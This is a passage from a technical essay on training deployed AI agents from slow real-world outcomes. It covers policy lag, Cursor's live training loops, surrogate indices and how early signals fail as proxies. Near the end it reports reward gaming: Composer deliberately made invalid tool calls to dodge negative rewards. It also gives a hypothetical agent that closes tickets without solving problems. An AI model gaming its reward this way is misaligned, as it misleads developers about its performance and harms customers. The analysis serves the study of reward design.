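Suppose a company releases a new checkpoint every five hours, the pace Jackson and colleagues report for their coding agent, but trains on outcomes that arrive after 90 days. Ninety days contain 432 five-hour periods, so each outcome comes from a checkpoint that is 432 releases old. If each release combines ten gradient steps, that checkpoint is 4,320 steps behind the current one.

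If the largest stable learning rate kept falling in proportion to the lag, updating more often would gain the company very little. Switching from weekly updates to one every five hours would multiply the lag of 13 updates by 33, so each update could move the weights only a thirty-third as far. The company would make 33 times as many updates during the wait, so the largest total movement would be about the same.

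This inference goes far beyond the evidence. The longest interval that Song and colleagues tested was 32 updates, and they used small models, mathematics problems and GRPO without extra corrections for lag. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same problem, while a customer usually has each conversation only once. A deployed agent would therefore need another baseline, and its training might be more or less stable.

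Even if the proportional rule holds, it does not show how much the agent could learn during the wait. In Pan's experiments, GRPO without a working clip ran for 100 updates without collapsing, with an interval of 64 and a learning rate of 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. The interval multiplied by the learning rate was 40 times the smallest product at which Song and colleagues' models collapsed. In a run of 300 updates, accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 72%, so this setting was not entirely safe. The safe amount of movement evidently varies a great deal with the model, the task and the software, so a developer would have to measure it for each agent.

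Better methods could also weaken the proportional rule. Ritter and colleagues show that training can remain stable at a lag of about 400 updates. But their method keeps the data-producing policy fixed for all 400 updates, which a company releasing a new checkpoint every five hours would not do. The outcomes arriving each day would come from a different old checkpoint, and the training target would be an improved version of that checkpoint rather than of the current agent. In the coding example, if the rewards were always exactly 0.6 and 0.5 and β were 0.1, the target would write a test first 73% of the time, so training would pull the current agent down from 80%.

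### Freezing the agent during the wait

The company could instead keep one checkpoint in service until its outcomes arrive. The first update would then use on-policy data, because the current agent would still be the one that produced the conversations. The company could make many more updates before the next release, with the lag growing from zero as training proceeds.

The 90-day wait limits the agent to fewer than four dependent cycles a year, with or without freezing. Freezing may even allow more learning in each cycle. In the theory of Song and colleagues, stability depends on the average lag. If a frozen agent's training takes 432 updates, the lag averages about 216, while the agent with constant releases has a lag of 432 at every update. The frozen agent could therefore use a learning rate about twice as high, though this is also an extrapolation.

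The programming experiment by Ritter and colleagues suggests that collecting rollouts in a few large rounds can work as well as collecting new ones at every training step. They collected rollouts from a fixed model, trained it for about 400 updates, then collected rollouts from the trained model and trained again. The final model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a public model that started from the same base and trained for 650 steps with 1,024 new rollouts in each. Ritter and colleagues used about 200,000 rollouts in total, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000.

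With a 97-day cycle, two such rounds would take 194 days, while 650 rounds that each waited for new outcomes would take more than 170 years. However, a company with one noisy renewal result per conversation would probably learn less from each round than Ritter and colleagues did. Their base model could already solve many of the problems, it had eight attempts at each one in the first round, and tests scored every attempt. They also reported the best of four checkpoints from the second round. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) also favours training on rollouts from a fixed policy, partly because it is simpler and more stable. The main theoretical risk it identifies is that the model can move too far from the policy that produced its data.

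The main drawback of freezing the agent is that users have to keep dealing with its known faults. If the frozen agent quotes the wrong cancellation fee, the company will want to fix it the same day. The fix creates some lag between the version that produced the results and the version being trained, but a narrow fix may leave most conversations unchanged, and their outcomes would remain nearly on-policy.

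The company could also use old outcomes to train a reward model, which predicts from the text of a conversation whether the customer will stay. The reward model could score today's conversations immediately, so the agent would train on its own recent work and the policy lag would disappear. But the predictions would be reliable only for conversations similar to those from 90 days ago. If the agent began to use a new kind of reply, the reward model might score it wrongly, and if the score was too high, training would make the reply more common.

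Another option is to keep only the successful old rollouts and train the agent to imitate them. This avoids importance ratios and the harmful updates from failed rollouts, but it copies the older agent's habits. Suppose the old coding agent wrote a test first in half of its rollouts, and succeeded in 60% of those and 50% of the rest. About 55% of its successes would then begin with a test. A current agent that writes a test first 80% of the time would do so less often after imitating these successes, and would become worse. Imitating old successes is more useful for rare tasks, where the current agent has few good habits to lose.

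### Changes in the world during the wait

Freezing the agent keeps its policy the same, but its customers, code and tools can still change during the 90 days. Behdin and colleagues distinguish these changes from data that becomes stale because the policy has changed. They list four sources of change after deployment: the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals, and situations that never occurred in training. For the telephone company, examples could be customers who learn to ask for credits because the agent grants them easily, a competitor's price cut, a decision to value satisfaction above retention, and a new type of contract.

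Importance ratios cannot correct for changes in the environment. An importance ratio is a rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the environment's probabilities cancel only if the environment has stayed the same. Otherwise, the developer would also need to know how the probability of every customer's response had changed, which nobody can observe directly.

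In the coding example, suppose the shop installs a tool in April that writes tests automatically. Writing a test first now only adds time, so its average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The reweighted February data still give a gradient of 0.1 in favour of writing the test, which was correct then. A perfectly on-policy agent would make the same mistake, because the outcomes it learns from would still predate the tool.

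The company can see some changes immediately, such as customers asking about a new contract or a software library having a new version, and it can give old outcomes from similar situations more weight. A change in how customers react to the same conversation is harder to detect. To detect it, the company could keep an old checkpoint running for a small group of customers and compare its results over time. If similar customers bring similar problems but the renewal rate changes, the cause is probably outside the agent. This comparison also takes 90 days because it relies on the same renewals.

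## Deployment loops compared with training on automatically checked tasks

The best-documented deployment loops avoid a 90-day wait by training on results that arrive within about a day. They still run far more slowly than training on tasks that a program can score.

### Cursor's two loops

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Cursor Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. When Jain described the system in September 2025, this came to over 400 million requests a day. The loop has four steps:

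1. Cursor releases a checkpoint to its users.
2. For each request, the checkpoint shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
3. The training system records whether the user accepts and converts the response into a reward.
4. The training program computes new weights for the next checkpoint.

Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles 25 to 33 million requests. Users accept or ignore a suggestion almost at once, so very little of the cycle is spent waiting for their response.

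Jain's example reward, 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, simplifies the one Cursor uses, which also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there. Cursor trained the Tab model itself to make no suggestion when it was likely to be wrong. Jain contrasts this with an older approach, in which a separate model filters out weak suggestions. For example, GitHub Copilot computed a score from 11 features of the situation and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

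The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The gain came almost entirely from removing suggestions that users would have rejected. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The total reward in Jain's example would roughly double, from 5 to 10.6.

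Cursor's coding agent, Composer, takes on larger jobs, and its users respond within an hour. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that they could release a new checkpoint every five hours, after collecting billions of tokens of interactions with the current one. They tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions (A/B testing). The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

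All these results for Tab and Composer are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins, and don't say how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent.

They describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress takes large batches. As a rough illustration, suppose 80% of edits persisted before training and a 2.28% relative improvement raised that share to 81.8%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference would take about 7,300 edits from each version. If fifty equal updates produced the improvement, detecting the effect of one update would take about 19 million edits from each version. The evaluations before each release therefore matter, and automatic tests are part of the loop even when users provide the reward.

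A company with less traffic could not run this loop as fast. The telephone company, with 1,000 conversations a day, would need about two weeks to collect 14,600 results, even if each one arrived immediately.

The longer tasks that Jackson and colleagues expect would also slow the loop. If users responded after eight hours instead of one and the other four hours of the cycle stayed the same, a cycle would take 12 hours, and the number of cycles per year would fall from 1,752 to 730.

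### Training on corrections and clicks

A programmer who rejects a suggestion often goes on to write the right code. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such code to train a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code immediately before and after the cursor, then tracks the file as the programmer works. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system extracts the text that is now between the two recorded passages. A language model cuts this text down to the length of a useful suggestion, further checks remove unreliable examples, and the completion model learns to produce the result.

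The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues also found that the gains extended to users outside the company and kept growing with more data. A correction contains more information than a reward because it shows that the old answer was wrong and supplies a better one. However, a programmer may leave the gap within minutes, long before anybody finds a defect in the code, so the model can learn to reproduce the programmer's mistakes.

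Meta has trained a language model, AdLlama, on the results of real advertisements. AdLlama rewrites the text of an advertiser's Facebook ad, and the advertiser chooses which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the training. The researchers used records of human-written ads to form about 7 million pairs that were identical except for their main text. They trained a reward model to give the higher score to the text with the higher click rate, then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly.

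Clicks are a noisy measure even with thousands of views per ad. Jiang and colleagues required at least 2,000 views for each text. At a click rate of 3%, that gives about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The reward model picked the better text in only 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

AdLlama still improved on the earlier model, which had learned only to imitate selected ads. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, its click rate was about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the earlier model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The evidence is moderately strong, since a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the models were equally good. Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads.

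AdLlama was trained in a single round on old data, so it did not learn from the results of its own ad texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the process with those results. If every round needed another ten-week test, the company could complete at most five rounds a year. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a usable signal.

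### Forecasts scored the next day

For a forecasting agent, the real outcome can arrive the next day. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents on such outcomes. The system gathers events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions a day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature on a certain date will be between 84 and 85°F. After removing unsuitable and repetitive questions, it keeps 500.

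At 20:00, the system collects the questions. The agent has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and it makes four attempts at each question. The system stores all four rollouts. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the answers, adds the rewards to the stored rollouts, and updates the weights. The reward is

$$r = -(\hat{\pi} - z)^2$$

where π̂ is the forecast probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. On average, the agent does best by giving the true probability, but a single event can make a good forecast look bad.

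If the agent makes Tuesday's forecasts at 20:00, half an hour before it learns from Monday's results, those results first affect Wednesday's forecasts. The system therefore updates every day, but each set of forecasts takes two days to influence another, which allows about 183 such cycles a year. Collecting the new questions after the update would shorten the cycle to about a day.

Over five days, an average of 35.65% of answers were also unavailable at the scheduled hour, because websites published late or organisers had postponed or cancelled events. The system discarded those questions. With 500 questions and four attempts at each, this wastes about 713 rollouts a day and leaves about 1,290 for training. It also means the agent learns least about subjects whose results tend to come late. Han and colleagues list this as a limitation. For a separate benchmark, they wait two days for the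 answers, which increases the share they can use.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with three to eight billion weights each, for eight days on two processors. Afterwards, they tested the original models and all the daily checkpoints on the same 500 questions, so that a day of easier questions would not look like progress. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and the stated probabilities came closer to how often events happened. With 500 questions, chance can move an accuracy score up or down by about four percentage points, so the overall trend is better evidence than any one day's change. The trained models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not practised.

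Han and colleagues show that an agent can learn from outcomes that take a day to arrive. They don't show what happens when outcomes take months, because their system discards any that arrive after the next evening. Other researchers avoid the wait by training forecasting agents on questions whose answers are already known.

### Runs that a program can score

In training on verifiable rewards, the speed at which the model generates text usually limits the speed of training. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports an average of 266 seconds per training step for GRPO on reasoning and search tasks. Generating the rollouts took 264 of those seconds, while the weight update for the previous batch ran in parallel. The longest rollout determined the length of the step. A rollout of 16,000 tokens took 157 seconds when the model generated 102 tokens per second, and 446 seconds when it generated 36.

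A run of 300 such steps takes about 22 hours. Generation and updating overlap, so each update first affects the rollouts two steps later, a delay of about nine minutes.

Small experiments run at a similar pace on very little hardware. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes five runs on mathematics and puzzles that took 167 to 249 seconds per step on two or three processors. The slowest finished its 80 steps in under six hours. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes an agent that learned to use a search engine over 200 steps in about 12 hours, or 216 seconds per step. Each step used 64 questions, with five attempts at each. A language model simulated the search engine, so the developers didn't have to pay for 64,000 real searches.

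Coding agents need more time because their tasks are longer. *Li²SAO* (2026) trained for 200 steps on 64 processors and allowed each rollout up to 300 turns and 3,600 seconds. Even if every step waited for a rollout that used the full hour, generating the rollouts one batch after another would take just over eight days. The actual system avoids waiting for whole rollouts by sending new weights to agents that are still working.

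The largest runs take days or weeks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning took about 198 hours on 512 processors. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports two months on 512 processors for another large model, but that time includes imitation training and experiments as well as the final run.

Checking answers at this scale takes a lot of engineering. INTELLECT-3's developers ran up to 15 tests on each coding solution and used more than 4,000 isolated containers at once. With a standard set-up, starting a command could take 2.5 seconds because thousands of containers overloaded the control software. They built a faster route to the containers and could start a new one in under ten seconds.

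At these speeds, a developer can make hundreds of dependent corrections before a slow deployment loop makes one. At nine minutes per cycle, 300 dependent cycles take just under two days. They take 19 to 25 days at Cursor Tab's pace and about two months at Composer's. In FutureWorld they would take 20 months, and in a 97-day loop almost 80 years. The number of cycles doesn't measure how much the agent improves. One Composer release draws on billions of tokens, so it may improve the agent more than a small step on a few hundred rollouts would.

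### Starting again from the same point

Another advantage of program-scored tasks is that the agent can retry them from exactly the same starting point. In *Li²SAO*, every rollout begins in a fresh container with the same version of the project's code, so any files deleted in one attempt are back for the next.

The comparisons in GRPO are fair because all the attempts in a group are at the same problem, so a difference in outcome cannot be due to the problem's difficulty.

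Suppose the agent solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Across all problems, success or failure has a variance of 0.25, but most of that comes from the mixture of easy and hard problems. Within a single problem, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A developer can therefore detect a small difference between two habits with about a third as many attempts by testing both on the same problems instead of on unrelated ones.

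In *Learning on the job*, a talk on training agents in companies' existing workflows, Feng (2026) explains why an agent can't try several replies from the same point in a conversation with a live customer. A recorded conversation shows how the customer responded to one reply, but not how they would have responded to another. If the agent refused a caller a credit, the telephone company can't go back and see what would have happened if the agent had granted it. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, may then be impossible to use.

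The company can still assign replies at random and compare average outcomes across many customers. This shows which reply works better overall, but it needs more data because customers differ in ways unrelated to the agent.

Live tasks are hardest to repeat when the agent's action changes the person or system that produces the outcome. A forecast doesn't change tomorrow's weather, so Han and colleagues could score four forecasts against the same event. The advertising records also came close to repetition, because Meta had shown different texts with the same picture to thousands of people.

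*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out another obstacle, which is that a model's developers usually cannot access the environments where its users work. Those environments also tend to return error messages or written comments, and rarely a number that could serve as a reward. The paper's method extracts lessons from this text and trains them into the model, so it needs neither a reward nor a second attempt at the task.

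Repeatable environments also have faults. In one of Feng's training runs, network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail, and a failure could leave the whole rollout with no reward. If every failure did this, a rollout with five calls would have a 59% chance of avoiding it, and one with 20 calls would have a 12% chance. The model's responses became steadily shorter, although nothing in the reward function favoured short responses. Feng's example shows that a model can learn the faults of its training environment as well as the task.

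The table compares these loops, with the telephone company's 90-day renewals in the last row. The figure for AdLlama assumes a ten-week test for every round.

| Training loop | Time per dependent cycle | Cycles per year | Can the agent repeat a task? | Noise in one result | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems (*Replay, Don't Resample*) | 9 minutes | About 59,000 | Yes | Low | A correct answer |
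| Coding in containers (*Li²SAO*) | Up to about an hour | About 8,800 or more | Yes | Low | Passing tests |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 4,380 to 5,840 | No | High | An accepted suggestion |
| Composer | 5 hours | 1,752 | No | High | Users' response to the work |
| FutureWorld | 2 days | 183 | Yes, because forecasts don't affect events | High | The event itself |
| AdLlama | At least 10 weeks | At most 5 | Partly | High | Clicks, in place of purchases |
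| Renewals | 97 days | 3.8 | No | High | Whether the customer stays |

### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Training on automatically checked tasks is the fastest and most repeatable, but it can reward the wrong thing. Four maintainers of three widely used Python projects tested this by reviewing 296 code changes written by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and checks solutions with the projects' tests. The maintainers judged each change as if somebody had submitted it to their project, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it.

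Human reviewers are inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so the researchers divided every approval rate by 0.68. An agent with 34% approval, for example, would score 50%. After this correction, agents still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

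Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem, despite passing the tests. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the agents had only one attempt, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't produce acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

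Tests can also reject good work. In an audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI found that tests from real pull requests can fail valid solutions because developers wrote them to check one particular change. The maintainers found this error in only one of the 27 problems they checked for it, but that is a small sample from one benchmark. In mathematics, INTELLECT-3's rule-based checker also marked some correct answers wrong, so the developers had a second model review every answer that failed.

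A test that accepts a bad solution trains the agent to produce more like it, and one that rejects a good solution trains the agent to avoid it and imitate whatever the original developer did. Collecting more rollouts fixes neither error, because the same solution gets the same wrong result each time.

The tasks also differ from real work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public benchmarks with CursorBench, an internal set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions with agents. The median CursorBench task requires 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. CursorBench instructions are shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055, so the agent has to work out more of what the user wants. Cursor adds that some models can reproduce solutions to public problems from memory, and that high scores on public benchmarks correlate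 only loosely with usefulness in practice.

Cursor has responded mainly by making its simulated tasks more realistic. It trained Composer 2 in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools users have, and never used the same prompt twice. It also rewarded coding style and communication as well as correctness. For the next version, Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So although Cursor can train on real users every five hours, it does most of its training without them. Jackson and colleagues explain that live training helps because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

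### When slower feedback is worth the wait

Slower feedback is worth waiting for when it reveals failures that the fast signal cannot detect. Suppose a coding agent fails at 40 of every 100 tasks. Tests detect 20 of those failures, and only a human reviewer would notice the other 20. If each dependent cycle removes 1% of the remaining failures that its signal can detect, 300 cycles of training on tests reduce the failures that tests detect from 20 to about 1. At nine minutes per cycle, that takes about two days. The agent still fails at about 21 tasks, and further training on the same tests can remove at most one more failure, unless what the agent learns also happens to reduce the failures that tests miss.

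Starting with the slow signal would waste time, because tests can remove the first 20 failures much sooner. Once the tests have little left to teach, even a slow loop can be better than a fast one. Halving the remaining 20 failures takes 69 cycles at 1% per cycle:

| Signal | Time per cycle | Time to halve the remaining failures |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions, if they reveal these failures | 5 hours | 2 weeks |
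| A colleague's review after two days | 2.2 days | 5 months |
| Defects or renewals after 90 days | 97 days | 18 years |

The 18-year estimate assumes that each cycle makes only a small correction, but a developer with so few cycles would try to make larger ones. The table also assumes that all three signals reveal the failures equally well, but a user who accepts code after a quick look may miss what a careful reviewer would catch. Review is a useful compromise because it covers much of the gap that the maintainers found between passing tests and acceptable code, and it takes days instead of months. However, people have time to review only a limited number of changes.

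The harm an agent's mistakes can do during training matters too. A bad suggestion from Cursor Tab only distracts the programmer for a moment, so Cursor can let millions of users try a new checkpoint. An agent that grants refunds or changes a company's database can do lasting damage while it learns. Its developer has good reason to use simulated tasks until the agent is fairly reliable, even where real outcomes would be more accurate.

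When an outcome such as a renewal takes 90 days, a developer could train several checkpoints on faster signals and use renewals only to choose between them, which requires a single 90-day wait.

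## Replacing a late outcome with an early signal

An early signal is a quickly measured quantity that a developer uses in place of a late outcome. If the telephone company trains checkpoints on early signals and uses renewals only to choose between checkpoints, it needs signals that predict renewals. Possible signals include the customer calling again about the same problem, or asking when the contract ends, within two weeks of a conversation. With a two-week signal and a week's turnaround, the company could complete 17 dependent cycles a year instead of 3.8, but those cycles would improve renewals only to the extent that the signal predicts them.

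### Predicting the outcome from past cases

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one prediction. They designed the method for social programmes whose effects take years to appear, and it needs two sets of data. The older set contains people's early signals and their late outcomes. The newer set comes from an experiment and shows who received the new treatment and what their early signals were, but not yet their outcomes. The surrogate index is the average outcome of past cases with the same signals and background:

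$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,] \quad \text{(in the older data)}$$

Y is the late outcome, S stands for the early signals, and X is what the company knew beforehand, such as the type of contract. If the experiment assigns customers to versions at random, the estimated effect of a new version is the difference in the average index:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid \text{new version}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid \text{old version}\,]$$

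Suppose past customers who called again within two weeks were 10 percentage points less likely to renew, and those who asked for their contract's end date were 30 points less likely. With a new checkpoint, the share of customers who call again falls from 30% to 20%, but the share who ask for the end date rises from 5% to 10%. The fall in repeat calls adds 1 point to predicted renewals (0.10 × 10), and the extra questions subtract 1.5 (0.05 × 30). The index predicts a loss of half a point, although repeat calls alone would have suggested an improvement. To train on the index, the company would wait two weeks after each conversation, then use the conversation's value of μ as its reward.

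The method depends on two main assumptions. Surrogacy means that the new version affects the outcome only through the early signals, so once the company knows the signals, knowing which version handled the call doesn't help predict the outcome. Comparability means that the same signals lead to the same average outcome in the new data as in the old. Athey and colleagues show that nobody can test these assumptions with the two data sets alone, because neither records both the version and the outcome.

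They tested the index on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In a trial that began in the late 1980s, 4,405 people in Riverside could join the programme and 1,040 in a control group could not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers put Riverside's long-term results aside and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places. They then compared its estimates with the simpler method of averaging the effect so far:

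| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded over time, so the early average was nearly twice the true figure. The index accounted for this fading because it included data on how employment had developed elsewhere. After a year and a half, its estimate was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result.

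The researchers then used the full data to check the assumptions. With six quarters of signals, surrogacy passed the test, but comparability failed because people with the same early record later had somewhat lower employment in Riverside than in the other places. The estimate was also much less certain than it looked, since without the surrogacy assumption the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4.

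The test was also easier than predicting renewals because the early signal was part of the outcome being predicted. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. A repeat call is not part of a renewal, so the company would have to predict the whole outcome.

Evidence from business is similar. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares an index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those estimated with actual revenue. Choosing whom to target based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, says many companies use a simpler method. They take the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate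 of its long-run effect. In the GAIN trial, the correct conversion factor would have been 1.3 after one quarter and 0.55 after six.

### Revising the prediction as evidence arrives

The surrogate index scores a conversation once, after two weeks. A value function makes a prediction at every stage. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define it as the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect when it starts from situation s and continues for H steps:

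$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_t \,\Big|\, S_1 = s\Big]$$

If the only reward is 1 for a customer who is still there after 90 days, V is the probability that the customer stays. Temporal-difference learning estimates V by moving each prediction towards the next one:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

α (alpha) sets the size of the correction, and γ (gamma) reduces the weight of later rewards. In this example, α is 0.1 and γ is 1.

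Suppose the company predicts that 85% of customers will stay when a conversation ends. After two quiet weeks the prediction rises to 90%, and after a repeat call it falls to 70%. When a customer calls again, the term in brackets is 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15, so on day 14 the company lowers its prediction for the end of such a conversation from 85% to 83.5%. The customer is still there on day 90, so the prediction for customers who call again rises from 70% to 73%.

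The training program can also use the −0.15 as an early reward for the agent's reply, but the 70% came from customers whose 90 days were already over. If a new checkpoint angers customers so much that only half of those who call again stay, the value function will keep predicting about 70% until that checkpoint's own results arrive.

Spotify uses partial evidence in a different way to recommend podcasts. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding new shows that listeners will return to. The outcome is the number of days on which a person listens to a show in the 59 days after first trying it, and each day reveals part of that number. The method learns from 200 older shows how listening on early days relates to listening on later ones.

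As an invented example, suppose the average show gets 1.2 days of listening in the first ten days and 2.2 days afterwards, and each extra early day is associated with 1.5 extra later days. A new show that gets 1.6 days in the first ten is 0.4 above average, so its predicted total for the full period is 1.6 + 2.2 + 1.5 × 0.4, or 4.4 days. The method also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. It then draws a plausible value for each show at random and recommends the show with the highest draw, so that shows with uncertain predictions are still recommended sometimes.

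With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then simulated 180 days of choosing among 200 new shows. An algorithm that waited for complete outcomes chose without any information for the first 60 days. One that used only whether people came back the next day did well for about a month but then stopped improving, because it had settled on a few shows that were not the best over two months. The algorithm that used each day's listening performed almost as well as one that received every complete outcome immediately.

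A later paper with the same main title, *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), reports a simulation in which a new show replaced an old one every day. Waiting for complete outcomes did no better than using the next-day signal, while using partial outcomes cut the loss by more than half. But without what it had learned from older shows, the partial-outcome method did about as badly as waiting. Spotify adopted the approach after a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users, though its live system ranks shows without deliberately exploring uncertain ones.

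For a deployed agent, each new checkpoint would correspond to a new show. A company with a dozen similar checkpoints has much less history to learn from than Spotify had with 200 different shows. Spotify's outcome also includes the early days of listening, just as the outcome in the GAIN trial included the first six quarters.

### Fast selection and slow judgement

A developer can also keep the early signal and the late outcome separate, and use the signal only to decide which candidates deserve a live test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe such a system at YouTube. Its language-model agents do the work of engineers who improve the model that ranks videos:

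1. An offline agent wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results on recorded data.
2. Once a day, an online agent ranks the candidates and gives the best ones a share of live traffic.
3. Live results arrive over days or weeks, and the online agent ends the tests of candidates that have fallen in the ranking.
4. Both agents read a shared journal of every configuration, its offline score and any live results.

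The journal lets the offline agent avoid kinds of change that scored well on recorded data but failed with users. The agents' weights stay the same, so the agents learn only from what the journal adds to their instructions.

For most changes, the offline score is the model's prediction error. When the agent changes the reward, these errors are no longer comparable, because predicting only clicks is easier than predicting both clicks and satisfaction. In that case, the system measures how well the model's predictions match something users did, such as watching a video for a long time.

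Wang and colleagues report live results for seven changes to one part of YouTube. Six significantly improved that part's main metric, by 0.09% to 0.21%, but only four significantly improved the metric for YouTube as a whole. The slow loop found one of the successful changes, an adjustment to settings in the reward, in two weeks and without any offline score, after engineers had tried for months. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand. But the paper doesn't report how many candidates with good offline scores failed in live tests, so it is hard to judge how well the fast loop's scores predict live results.

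The telephone company's slow loop would take longer. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the renewal rate from 90% to 91% takes about 13,500 conversations with each version. At 1,000 conversations a day, comparing six versions takes 81 days, and the last results arrive 90 days after that. If the company could reliably use an early signal to narrow the six versions to two, the test would take 117 days instead of 171.

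### More closed tickets and fewer customers

A signal that predicted the outcome in past data can stop predicting it once an agent trains on that signal. Suppose the telephone company rewards its agent for closing tickets during the first conversation. In the past, customers whose tickets were closed then renewed more often, mostly because the agent had solved their problems. But the agent can also close a ticket without solving the problem. Assume that 95% of customers renew if their problem is solved. If it isn't, 80% renew when the ticket stays open and a person follows up, but only 65% renew when the agent closes the ticket.

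| Out of 100 tickets | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and closed | 60 | 60 |
| Unsolved but closed | 5 | 30 |
| Unsolved and left open | 35 | 10 |
| All closed tickets | 65 | 90 |
| Renewals predicted from closed tickets | 88 | 91 |
| Actual renewals | 88 | 84.5 |

Before training, 93% of customers with closed tickets renewed, compared with 80% of the others. An index based on those rates predicts that closing 25 more tickets will add about three renewals. Instead, the company loses almost four, because the agent solved none of the extra tickets it closed. Surrogacy has failed, since the chance of renewal after a closed ticket now depends on which version of the agent closed it.

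This failure is more likely in training than in a single experiment, because an experiment tests one change that somebody chose for other reasons, while training tries many variations and reinforces whichever ones raise the signal. Closing a ticket is usually easier than solving the problem. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases when adverts are informative, but a misleading advert can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. They suggest adding time spent on the website as a second signal. The telephone company could likewise count repeat calls, which would expose many of the tickets that were closed without solving the problem.

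The same reversal can happen even when the agent isn't gaming the signal. Customers with simple problems may be more likely both to have their tickets closed and to renew, so past data overstate how much closing tickets helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden common causes make estimates from early signals too high. Short-term engagement can then rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

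### Two faults in Composer's reward

Cursor's developers have found two faults of this kind in the reward for Composer. One was that the training system at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid a negative reward.

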